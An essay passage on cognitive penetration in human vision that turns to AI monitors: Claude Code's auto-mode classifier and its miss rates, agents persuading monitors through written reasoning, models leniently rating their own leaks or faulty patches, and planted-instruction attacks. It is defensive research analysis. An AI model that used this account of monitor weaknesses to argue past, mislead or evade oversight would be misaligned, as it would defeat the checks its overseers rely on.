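The researchers preferred measures on which a cooperative participant would not know which answer to give. In one experiment, people had to stand at a set distance from either chocolates or dog faeces. If the chocolates looked nearer than they were, people would have to stand farther back to make the distance look right. They did stand farther from the chocolates than from the faeces, although someone trying to please the experimenter would more likely have moved towards the chocolates. This makes compliance a less plausible explanation,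 but it doesn't settle whether the chocolates looked nearer or people only judged them to be nearer.

### Pictures, attention and memory

Some experimenters compare responses to different pictures, which may differ in more than their meaning. Levin and Banaji showed people a Black face and a White face with the same average brightness, and the Black face looked darker. Readers can see this for themselves, which makes it more persuasive than most claimed effects. But the pictures also differed in their patterns of light and shadow. For instance, the Black face had a darker jawline and seemed more strongly lit.

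Firestone and Scholl blurred both faces until most viewers said they belonged to people of the same race. Viewers who said this still judged the blurred Black face to be darker. Differences in light and shadow are therefore enough to produce an effect without racial categories. Firestone and Scholl acknowledge that race could still contribute to the original effect, but further experiments would have to show it.

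Attention can also explain some results. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that people can see with either of two faces in front. Because viewers can switch between the two views at will, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that they change what they see by changing their assumptions about the object. Later experiments found that the switch depends on which corner of the cube a person attends to, since attended surfaces tend to look closer. Similarly, golfers who putt well report a larger hole, but this effect disappears when something hides the hole as they strike the ball. Firestone and Scholl admit that researchers have tested this pitfall less thoroughly than the others.

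The last pitfall concerns recognition, which requires matching what one sees to something in memory. Gantman and Van Bavel flashed strings of letters for 40 to 60 milliseconds and asked people whether each was a word. People did better with morally relevant words such as "illegal" than with others such as "limited", and the researchers concluded that moral words reach awareness more easily. But the moral words were related to each other, and reading "crime" makes "guilty" easier to retrieve from memory. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words for clothing and then for transport, and found the same advantage for both.

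In a related experiment, Lupyan and Spivey asked people to find a blocky symbol among its mirror images. People found it faster if they were told to think of the shapes as a 2 and a 5. When Klemfuss and colleagues kept a copy of the target on the screen throughout the search, so that nobody had to remember it, the advantage of the labels disappeared. This suggests that the labels had helped people remember the target.

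### Is the standard too strict?

Firestone and Scholl say that a single effect that avoids all six pitfalls would refute their claim. Witt and colleagues responded with a computer game in which players catch a moving ball with a paddle. Players with a small paddle, who found the ball harder to catch, judged it to be moving faster. When the ball was equally easy to catch with either paddle, the paddle's size did not affect how fast the ball seemed.

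Witt and colleagues then tried to rule out the other explanations. The effect was the same in players who tended to follow the experimenters' hints and in those who tended to ignore them. It also persisted when players had to count flashes on the screen, which occupied their attention. In another version, players could move the paddle only once per trial and had to time the movement. They moved earlier with the small paddle, as they would if the ball looked faster.

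Firestone and Scholl doubt that people's actions reveal how something looks to them. An experienced driver knows that objects in a passenger-side mirror are closer than they appear, and acts on that knowledge. Similarly, a player who thinks a small paddle requires an early start might move early no matter how fast the ball looks. The game remains one of the better candidates for a real effect on perception, but the timing of players' movements alone cannot rule out that they are acting on such a belief.

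Other commentators thought no experiment could meet the standard. Vinson and colleagues pointed out that even a simple visual task requires people to understand instructions, remember them and attend to the right things, so they doubted that vision could be observed by itself. Others called the thesis unfalsifiable. Firestone and Scholl answered that the results of every case study in their article, whoever ran it, could have contradicted the thesis. The backpack could still have made hills seem steeper after the cover story, and clothing words could have lacked the advantage found for moral words.

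Beck and Clevenger objected to Firestone and Scholl's comparison between shifting attention and turning off the lights. When people search for humans or vehicles while watching films, cells throughout much of the visual cortex change what they respond to, becoming more sensitive to the category the person is looking for. Cells in the primary visual cortex can also carry different information about the same lines, depending on the task. Beck and Clevenger concluded that a viewer's goals change how the visual system works.

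Firestone and Scholl had already acknowledged that attention can interact with vision in more complex ways than a spotlight does. Their explanation of the Necker cube requires only that a person focus on one corner. The findings about brain cells don't undermine that explanation, but they make it harder to dismiss every effect of attention as a change in input.

### The dispute over the grey banana

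Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner, who have all worked on memory colour, argue that their experiments avoid all six pitfalls. They matched the pictures for average brightness and started each one in a random colour, so that participants could not just adjust it by a fixed amount in one direction. Objects with no typical colour, such as a striped sock, produced no shift, and neither did a white golf ball. They also corrected a description of their results. Participants had compared the banana with a grey background and adjusted it. They had never rated a grey banana as yellow, which might have reflected their opinions about bananas.

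They explain the effect as a sensible way of handling uncertainty. The eye's signal is never perfectly reliable, so the visual system combines it with what the person knows about the object. A simple version of their model is

p = (1 − w)s + wm

where s is the colour that the senses indicate, m is the object's remembered colour, w is the weight given to memory, and p is the colour the person sees. Let 0 stand for grey, 100 for the yellow of a typical banana, and negative numbers for blue. If w is 0.074, a grey banana looks like 7.4, which is slightly yellow. To make it look grey, the person has to set it to about −8, because 0.926 × (−8) + 0.074 × 100 is roughly 0. This matches the average shift of 8% in the 2006 experiment, so memory would need only a small weight to explain the result.

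Valenti and Firestone (2019), in *Finding the "odd one out"*, call memory colour the strongest evidence that knowledge affects vision, but they doubt that it changes how things look. One study estimated the effect for photographs of bananas at 22%, and Valenti and Firestone think a shift that large should be obvious to anyone who looks at a grey banana. They also see conflicting evidence about the cause. Blurring a picture of fruit weakens the effect even when people still know what the fruit is, which suggests that the visual system has learned to associate shapes with colours. But a plain round tin produces a large effect when it carries the logo of Nivea, a skin cream sold in blue tins, and this seems to require knowledge of the brand.

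Their alternative explanation is that participants are being cautious. "Grey" covers a range of shades, some warmer and some cooler. Someone who wants to be sure a banana has no yellow left may adjust it slightly past neutral to a bluish grey, even if the banana looks to them exactly as it would to someone who had never seen one.

To test this, Valenti and Firestone asked people which of several objects looked most different in colour from the rest. For example, the objects might be a grey disc, a grey banana and a slightly bluish banana. If memory adds yellow to both bananas, the bluish one should look grey, like the disc, while the grey one should look yellowish and stand out. The visual system would make this comparison at once, but participants could hardly work out the predicted answer by reasoning. In four experiments using such comparisons, the memory colour effects disappeared or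 reversed.

This is the best evidence against the perceptual explanation, but researchers continue to find memory colour effects. *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision* (Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani, 2026) tested the uncertainty model's prediction that memory should have more weight at the edge of vision, where people see colour poorly. Participants adjusted the colour of familiar objects either at the centre of their gaze or 10 degrees to the side, and the paper reports a stronger effect at the side. The result fits the model, but it may also fit Valenti and Firestone's alternative. Where people distinguish colours less well, someone who adjusts towards blue to be safe can go further before noticing that the object is no longer grey.

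*Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous* reports another recent experiment, which looked for the effect in ambiguous images. The paper describes memory colour as "extremely controversial" but reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

Even if knowledge changes the colour people experience, it might do so through imagination. In a 1965 experiment, people adjusted a background to match an orange-red shape, and they chose a redder background when the shape was a heart than when it was a circle or a square. The philosopher Fiona Macpherson suggests that they formed a mental image of a red heart, which blended with what they saw. She regards this as cognitive penetration. Ned Block, another philosopher, accepts that such blending happens but questions whether penetration matters if this is all it involves. Mental images take a second or more to form, and he thinks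 one could exclude such slow, deliberate mixtures from perception to keep a boundary between seeing and thinking.

### Predictions in the brain

The uncertainty model belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Higher levels of processing send predictions to lower levels, which send back the errors, and the brain revises its predictions to reduce those errors. This account has some anatomical support, since the visual cortex receives many connections from later stages of processing. The philosopher Andy Clark concluded in 2013 that the line between perception and cognition is fuzzy and may even vanish.

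Firestone and Scholl reply that the theory explains too much. In some illusions, people see drawings move even though they know the drawings are still. If knowledge freely influences vision, it should correct these illusions. If the theory uses downward connections to explain cases where knowledge changes what people see, but is also compatible with cases where it doesn't, it can't predict which will happen.

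Another commentator, Moshe Gur, argued that the connections are too coarse to alter the fine detail that people see, such as the shape of a freckle. Only the first visual area represents that detail. Signals returning to it come through cells that each respond to a patch of the scene at least as wide as a palm at arm's length, so they could not selectively change anything smaller. This is a good objection to claims about fine detail, but it leaves open whether such signals could tint a large object.

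Some philosophers who take predictive processing seriously also deny that it makes all of vision penetrable. Jakob Hohwy argues in *The Predictive Mind* (2013) that beliefs should affect perception mainly when the sensory signal is noisy or ambiguous. When the signal is clear, the errors it produces outweigh the higher-level prediction. This would explain why believing the two lines are equal does so little to weaken the Müller-Lyer illusion, which people see in good light and with time to look.

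Zoe Drayson argues more generally, in *Modularity and the Predictive Mind* (2017), that the highest level of a predictive hierarchy need not influence the lowest, even though each level receives predictions directly from the level above. Probabilistic influence doesn't always pass along a chain. For example, learning that a playing card is black makes it more likely to be the ace of spades, and learning that it is the ace of spades makes it certain to be an ace, but learning that it is black leaves the chance of an ace at 1 in 13. A low level of vision could likewise depend on the level just above it while remaining independent of the person's beliefs.

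### An illusion across cultures

The evidence that the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between societies comes largely from a project that Marshall Segall and colleagues published in the 1960s. They showed 12 versions of the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups and counted how often each person chose the line that the illusion makes look longer. The illusion was strong for people in Evanston, Illinois, and almost absent for the San of the Kalahari. The researchers suggested that people who grow up among carpentered buildings learn to read the arrowheads as the corners of rooms and houses.

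In 2006, McCauley and Henrich took these findings as evidence of diachronic (long-term) influence on vision. They also thought that most people in human history probably did not see the illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares diachronic influence to learning a language. Children learn different languages depending on where they grow up, but the system that processes speech may still be encapsulated once it has developed.

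Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, dispute the findings themselves. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a common description of the people psychologists usually study.) They first point out that many animals are susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion. In one experiment, researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the guppies then saw the Müller-Lyer figure, they chose the line that looks longer to people. These guppies had grown up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants.

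People can also feel the illusion by tracing raised lines with a finger. Blindfolded people felt two lines as equal when one was about 30% longer, compared with 28% for people who looked at the lines. People blind from birth feel the illusion too.

The most striking evidence comes from nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind with cataracts since early infancy. Gandhi and colleagues tested them within hours of removing their eyepatches after surgery. In every version of the figure, all nine chose the line that usually looks longer. The chance of this would have been 1 in 512 if each child had guessed once at random. Henrich and colleagues object that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude, and the children's earlier vision was uncertain. The experiments on touch partly address these objections, because they measured the illusion's strength and included people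 who had never been able to detect light.

Amir and Firestone also found serious problems in Segall's data. Segall's team excluded many participants for suspicious answer patterns, including more than half of some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu participants came closer to the Western groups. One tester admitted being tempted to ask participants to reconsider unexpected answers. Carpentry did not predict the results well either. Gold miners near Johannesburg were among the least susceptible, and all but two of the non-Western groups lived mainly in rectangular houses.

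These findings make it very unlikely that carpentered surroundings create the illusion. They are less decisive against the weaker claim that experience changes the illusion's strength, because nine children all choosing the same line shows that the illusion is present but not how strong it is. The carpentry hypothesis is now widely disputed, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*. Whether culture affects visual perception more broadly remains an open question. Researchers who compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages report profound differences in how these groups see other figures, including the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines appear to slope.

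### One change in answers, two explanations

A change in what people report does not by itself show where in the system the change happened. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such choices, makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a person calls a patch "bright" whenever its apparent brightness x exceeds a threshold c. A cheerful mood might make every patch look brighter by an amount d. Alternatively, it might leave the patches looking the same and lower the person's threshold by d. The chance of answering "bright" is the same in both cases:

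P(x + d > c) = P(x > c − d)

An experimenter could not tell which had happened from these answers, however many they collected. Xie and Zhang had this problem when they showed people positive or negative words and then asked them to classify grey patches. People answered "brighter" more often after positive words but were no better at telling the patches apart, which fits either explanation.

Xie and Zhang therefore also measured people's pupils. The pupils narrowed less in response to a patch after positive words, which they took as evidence that the patch really looked brighter. But a wider pupil also lets in more light. Firestone and Scholl observed that the experiment had identified the pupil as the mechanism, and they consider a change in the light reaching the retina to be a change of input. The extra measurement made it less likely that only people's threshold had changed, but the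 two sides still disagreed about whether the words had affected visual processing.

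## Influence through what the monitor reads

A monitor that checks an agent's work relies on a record that the agent largely wrote. In the branch-deletion case, the agent chose the commands, and it may also have explained them and summarised what it found. Its goal of finishing the clean-up can affect the monitor's verdict through any of this text. The agent may argue that the user has already agreed to the deletion, or call the branches "stale", which makes deleting them sound routine. It may also leave out something important, such as a colleague's update to one of the branches that morning.

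Omission is a particular problem when the monitor sees only what the agent shows it. Claude Code's /goal feature keeps the agent working until a separate model judges that the agent has met a condition the user set. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this model cannot run commands or open files and judges only what the agent has shown in the conversation. A condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass" works because the agent has to run the tests, and their output appears in the transcript. "Finish the project" works badly because the agent can meet it just by saying the project is finished.

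### Persuasion by written reasoning

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether a model's reasoning could change a monitor's verdict on the same answer. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to comply with harmful requests, and others to prefer risky or safe options, or immediate or delayed rewards. They then gave each copy a written "constitution" that asked for the opposite, and had the copy reason before answering.

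As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and made more excuses. For example, one model that was supposed to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit took the immediate reward instead, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". Models trained to prefer safe options and models trained to prefer risky ones both produced such excuses, so the arguments supported whichever goal the researchers had trained into the model. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, psychologists' term for reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours.

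The monitor was the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. It judged each response twice, once from the constitution and the final answer alone, and once with the reasoning included. Howe and Carroll counted the violations the monitor caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. This number rose over training in all five tasks.

Because the answer stayed the same, the added reasoning probably caused these reversals. The rising count may not mean that the reasoning grew more persuasive, since violations also became more common during training. The count also leaves out any cases in which the reasoning corrected a mistaken approval. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reasoning can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, but it doesn't measure whether the monitor did worse overall.

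A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, approved at most two of about 60 responses for this reason, however long the model had trained. Howe and Carroll reply that developers usually choose small, cheap monitors. Passing difficult cases to a larger model may not help, because a small monitor that accepts the excuse won't pass the case on. Larger monitors can also be misled. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that the style of an agent's reasoning could lead judges, including GPT-4o, to overestimate the agent's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

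A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model reports it honestly, because the considerations that led to its answer may themselves be slanted. Training models to report their reasoning accurately would not solve this problem.

### Penetration or changed input

In the terms of the perception debate, this kind of persuasion changes the monitor's input. If someone else had written the same reasoning and answer, the monitor would have been just as likely to approve them. The verdict depends on the text and the monitor's own store, so the monitor meets the earlier condition for insulation.

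Still, persuasion is much less trivial than closing one's eyes to see darkness, because an argument works through its meaning, and the monitor treats its content as evidence about the action. The influence is therefore coherent with the model's goal, as penetration would be. The support is also circular, as in Siegel's gossip example, because the monitor's approval may only repeat what the model told it.

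The monitor fails the simpler definition of isolation given at the start, which holds fixed only the action, the user's instructions and the relevant facts. This definition suits a monitor that blocks actions, because the commentary doesn't change what a command does.

The remedy depends on how the influence reaches the monitor, whichever definition a developer adopts. Giving the monitor separate weights or its own machine doesn't protect it from a misleading sentence in the transcript. The developer has to remove the sentence, check it against another source, or train the monitor to discount it. If the influence comes through weights that the two models share, editing the transcript may not remove it. A developer can begin to tell these cases apart by deleting the agent's commentary from a saved transcript and running the monitor again.

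### Claude Code's auto mode

In Anthropic's auto mode, a model called the classifier approves or blocks the agent's commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the agent's own messages, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and everything the tools return. The classifier generally checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Many other actions never reach it, such as reading files or editing them inside the project.

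Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot "talk the classifier into making a bad call". It removes tool outputs mainly because a file or web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Anthropic says the classifier rarely needs those outputs. If an agent tries to send a user's passwords to an unknown website, the user has not authorised it, whatever the agent read beforehand.

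The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If that verdict is to block, the classifier examines the same transcript again and reasons step by step before deciding. The reasoning stage sees only actions that the quick check flagged, so it can release an action but cannot catch one that the quick check missed. Anthropic measured both stages on real tool calls by its employees, on real cases of overstepping, and on invented attempts to send data to outsiders:

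| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overstepping actions missed (of 52) | Data-theft attempts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but it also lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. The 17% false-negative rate is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

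In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, though the user had never mentioned overwriting anything. Hiding the agent's prose from the classifier cannot prevent this mistake, because the ambiguity was in the user's request.

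Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. The version given the agent's messages and tool outputs did worse on the overstepping cases. The version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on user messages plus tool calls.

This comparison supports the design but doesn't show how much of the harm came from persuasion. The fuller transcript was longer and included tool outputs as well as the agent's prose. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. A version that added only the agent's prose would have better separated these two explanations.

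The filter also leaves in some text that the agent wrote, since the agent composes every command. Another gap appears when the agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, a separate model instance that follows its instructions. In the subagent's transcript, those instructions appear where the user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instructions when the agent delegates, while it can still compare them with what the user said. The classifier also checks the subagent's work before the main agent receives the results.

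### What the filter costs

Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123 on a shared computing cluster. The agent may have looked up the user's jobs and found exactly one, picked a job with a similar name, or made up the identifier. The lookup's output would help show which of these happened, but the classifier never sees it. Anthropic accepts this loss of information about where the agent got a detail in exchange for protection against planted instructions.

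In another example, from Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier assumes that a code repository is private unless it can read evidence that the repository is public. If the agent runs a command that shows the repository is public, the classifier does not see the output, but it does see a message from the user saying the same thing.

Sometimes the agent can make up for the missing information by writing a clearer command. For example, the classifier blocks a forced deletion whose target is a variable (a name standing for a folder) if the variable's value doesn't appear in the text it sees. The agent can then retry with the folder's full path, which makes the command easier to judge without adding any argument for it.

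In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. They refused the command in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode's rate stayed level.

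These figures are strong evidence that auto mode catches more obvious dangers than people who have grown used to clicking "approve". They are weaker evidence about influence from the monitored model, because the experimenters supplied the dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a software developer, agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the commands.

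### Facts in place of explanations

In March 2026, Willison quoted a warning from the documentation that the classifier might allow a risky action if it lacked context about the user's environment. Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and recommended improvements. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context about repository visibility, the state of the user's files, and which data may go where. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

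Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) treats what a monitor should see as a trade-off. A monitor needs enough detail to make a decision, but more text costs more to process, takes longer, and creates more places to hide planted instructions.

The new facts are less of a persuasion risk than the agent's account because they come from a different source. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for uncommitted changes and shows the classifier the result. The agent's goal doesn't influence how that result is worded.

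Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026 describes the same division. The requests that Claude Code sends to its classifier contain the user's messages, tool calls other than simple lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent also reads. They still exclude tool outputs, although a user's software can now attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read. This description covers only requests that Claude Code itself sends, and Anthropic is moving much of the review to its servers.

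OpenAI chose differently for Codex. According to the feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, among other things, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up itself, though it rarely does. OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overstepping cases. This result can't be compared directly with auto mode's because the test cases were different.

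A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides little evidence about which monitor has the better input, because most of the difference in its results comes from the agents. None of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, which has the stricter filter, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no such monitor.

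*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for supplying facts. Its system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what the command does, and gives a short report to a model that approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state.

They tested it on 102 tasks in which a user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote an important file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They varied what the approving model could read:

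| What the approving model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and report of effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and report of effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, more dialogue made the model more suspicious of dangerous and harmless tools alike, but the report let it distinguish them. Adding the full dialogue to the report made the results slightly worse, raising the number of harmful outcomes from one to about eight. This would be expected if the dialogue made harmful effects seem acceptable, but it is weak evidence that the agent persuaded the model, because the dialogue also included the user's request and tool outputs, and each task was run only once. The tasks also made the user's wishes unusually easy to infer, since hardly anyone would want a deployment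 tool to erase their source code. In the branch-deletion case, a report of effects would list the deleted branches but not whether the user wanted them deleted.

Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code. Harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on these tasks, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a broader set. Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model in this test, so the figures don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it.

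Outside information helps a monitor only if it is correct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave monitors a reference answer to use when checking a model's reasoning. When the reference was false and contradicted sound reasoning, the monitors flagged that reasoning 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they attributed the supposed error to a step in the middle of the reasoning. They apparently faulted sound steps because the conclusion didn't match the reference. A developer who replaces an agent's claims with outside information therefore needs to protect the source of that information.

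### What the reasoning can reveal

Withholding an agent's reasoning from the monitor also removes evidence. If an agent deletes a test file, the command looks the same whether the file was a duplicate or contained a test that the agent's code kept failing, but the reasoning may show which it was.

OpenAI found that reading the chain of thought helped a monitor in almost every setting it studied, across 13 evaluations comprising 24 test environments. Monitors that read the reasoning also gained more from extra computing time.

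Anthropic's experience differed partly because the two companies were mostly asking different questions. Some of OpenAI's evaluations changed the model's task, for instance by adding a hint, and asked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the model's behaviour. The model's reasoning is the natural place to look for that. Anthropic wanted to know whether an action went beyond what the user had allowed, which depends much more on the action and the user's words. But OpenAI also tested whether monitors could detect cheating on coding tasks, so the advantage of reading the reasoning isn't limited to questions about the reasoning itself.

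A model's visible answer often omits influences that its reasoning acknowledges. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which models acknowledged in their reasoning that a misleading hint had influenced them. A monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4% of these cases. This is a problem for a design like OpenAI's, whose reviewer reads the updates an agent writes for its user but not the hidden reasoning, where an admission may be more likely to appear.

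The reasoning can also fail to show what influenced the model. In the same study, the model did not acknowledge the hint in either place in 11.8% of the cases in which a hint influenced it. Researchers had hoped that monitoring would be more reliable on tasks too hard for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning, and in early experiments it was nearly perfect. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) has since reported failures on such tasks. Activations may provide some of the missing evidence. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), probes applied at the end of the reasoning detected motivated reasoning better than a small language model that read the full text.

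Anthropic regards blocking actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. Blocking may stop a rule-breaking command from a model that hides its intentions, and monitoring may reveal a plan in the reasoning of a model whose commands look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, and they recommend also monitoring the chain of thought.

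If the reasoning monitor can overturn the action monitor's block, the agent's arguments regain the influence that the filter was meant to remove. A developer can avoid this by letting the reasoning monitor block an action but never approve one that the action monitor has blocked. A persuasive excuse could then make the reasoning monitor useless in a particular case, but it couldn't weaken the check on the action. This rule produces more false alarms, since either monitor could stop harmless work.

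## Monitors that share a network with the model

Editing a transcript changes what a monitor reads, but it cannot separate the monitor from the model it checks if the two use the same network. When a model judges its own command, the monitor and the model share everything, while a probe has at least a few weights of its own.

### A model judging its own work

Khullar and colleagues asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions, and varied where each action appeared in the conversation. In the fresh-context format, the action appeared in a user's message with no sign of who had produced it. In the follow-up format, it appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the single-reply format, the model produced and rated the action in the same reply. Khullar and colleagues define "self-attribution bias" as the tendency to rate an action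 more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it.

In one test, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program's code) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own test suite determined which patches were correct. Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Perfect ratings have an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

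For patches written by GPT-5, one of the ten models, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the follow-up format and 0.89 in a single reply. Given one working and one faulty patch, the ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, and 11 in 100 when the model rated its patch as it wrote it. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so the monitor lost accuracy mainly on the patches that were most important to catch.

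In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from the software's maintainers, that encouraged insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own work. Because every patch in this set was insecure, the result measures leniency towards bad patches and doesn't show how the monitor treated good ones.

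In a simulation where an AI assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but rated the same leak 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

Khullar and colleagues review earlier research on self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own answers when choosing among several. Panickssery and colleagues linked it to GPT-4's ability to recognise its own text, and Wataoka and colleagues traced it to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. Self-preference can be harmless, since a stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Better quality can't justify self-attribution bias,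 because the model gives different ratings to the same action.

### Why labels did little and fixed tests missed the effect

Telling a model who had written a patch hardly changed its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed each model unsafe patches in a fresh context and either told it that it had written them, told it that another model had, or did not say who had written them. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across the three conditions. Placing the patch in the model's own turn had a much larger effect.

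The bias seems to need both the patch's position in the conversation and a match between the text and the model rating it. The follow-up format alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because the effect often disappeared when models rated other models' patches in the same format. Familiarity alone doesn't explain them either, because models rated their own patches accurately in a fresh context, where the patches were just as familiar. Khullar and colleagues infer that the model recognises its own answer in some way, but they did not identify the mechanism.

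This explains why ordinary tests, which often use a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, can miss the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the follow-up and single-reply formats. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that the format made no difference, and might then choose the follow-up question because it takes less computation. The server can reuse stored computation from the conversation instead of processing the transcript again in a fresh context. On-policy evaluation, which tests the monitor on outputs its own underlying model has just produced, would have revealed the loss.

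Fixed tests do detect the bias in some cases. Ratings also shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios, half involving phishing or scam emails, even though none of the tested models had produced the actions. All the experiments used short, fairly simple exchanges, so they do not show how large the bias would be after a coding agent had worked for hours and summarised its own earlier steps.

### A simple bias or penetration by a goal

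Khullar and colleagues varied who appeared to have taken an action, not the model's goal, so their experiment doesn't test the condition that a verdict should stay the same when only the goal changes. The experiment also changes the monitor's input slightly, because moving a patch into the model's own turn alters the markers that show who is speaking. A strict follower of Pylyshyn could therefore describe the result as a response to different input.

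That description is correct but not very reassuring, because the markers don't indicate whether a patch works. The self-judging monitor fails the simpler definition of isolation because leniency towards its own actions helps whatever goal produced them.

The evidence for coherent influence, in which the content of a goal shapes the verdict, is much weaker. If a belief like "I wrote this" caused the high ratings, telling the model that it wrote the patch should have raised them too, unless the model didn't believe it. The ratings also showed no sign of depending on what the patch was meant to achieve. A model might be just as lenient towards its own honest mistake as towards a security hole it had planted. A bias towards its own work, like the human tendency to stand by past choices, explains the results without invoking goals.

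Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training a model to pursue a goal and having it judge its own actions, only some of which serve that goal. If the model is equally lenient towards all of them, that would suggest an authorship bias, while more leniency towards those that serve the goal would suggest penetration.

Moving the action to a fresh context removed most of the authorship bias and requires little beyond some repeated computation. It would not remove a goal that training had put into the weights, because the same weights produce the verdict there. The models in these experiments had no planted goals, so their accuracy in a fresh context doesn't show that a model with such a goal would judge its own actions fairly.

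Khullar and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a monitor is colluding with another copy of itself because it approves its own model's harmful actions. An ordinary bias can produce the same pattern in a model that is not scheming.

### What a network expects and what it is shown

Even in a fresh context, a model's judgement draws on what is stored in its weights. In vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, that stored knowledge can easily override the input. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers matched what is normally true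 of the object.

Vo and colleagues also tested the models on six optical illusions, including the Müller-Lyer figure, using both the original figures and versions altered so that the well-known answer was wrong. In one altered version, for example, the two lines really do differ in length. The models averaged 78% on the originals and 24% on the altered versions, though one of the five, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did better on the altered ones. Most of the models gave the answer they had learned even when the picture contradicted it. This is almost the reverse of Fodor's example, in which knowledge fails to correct what people see.

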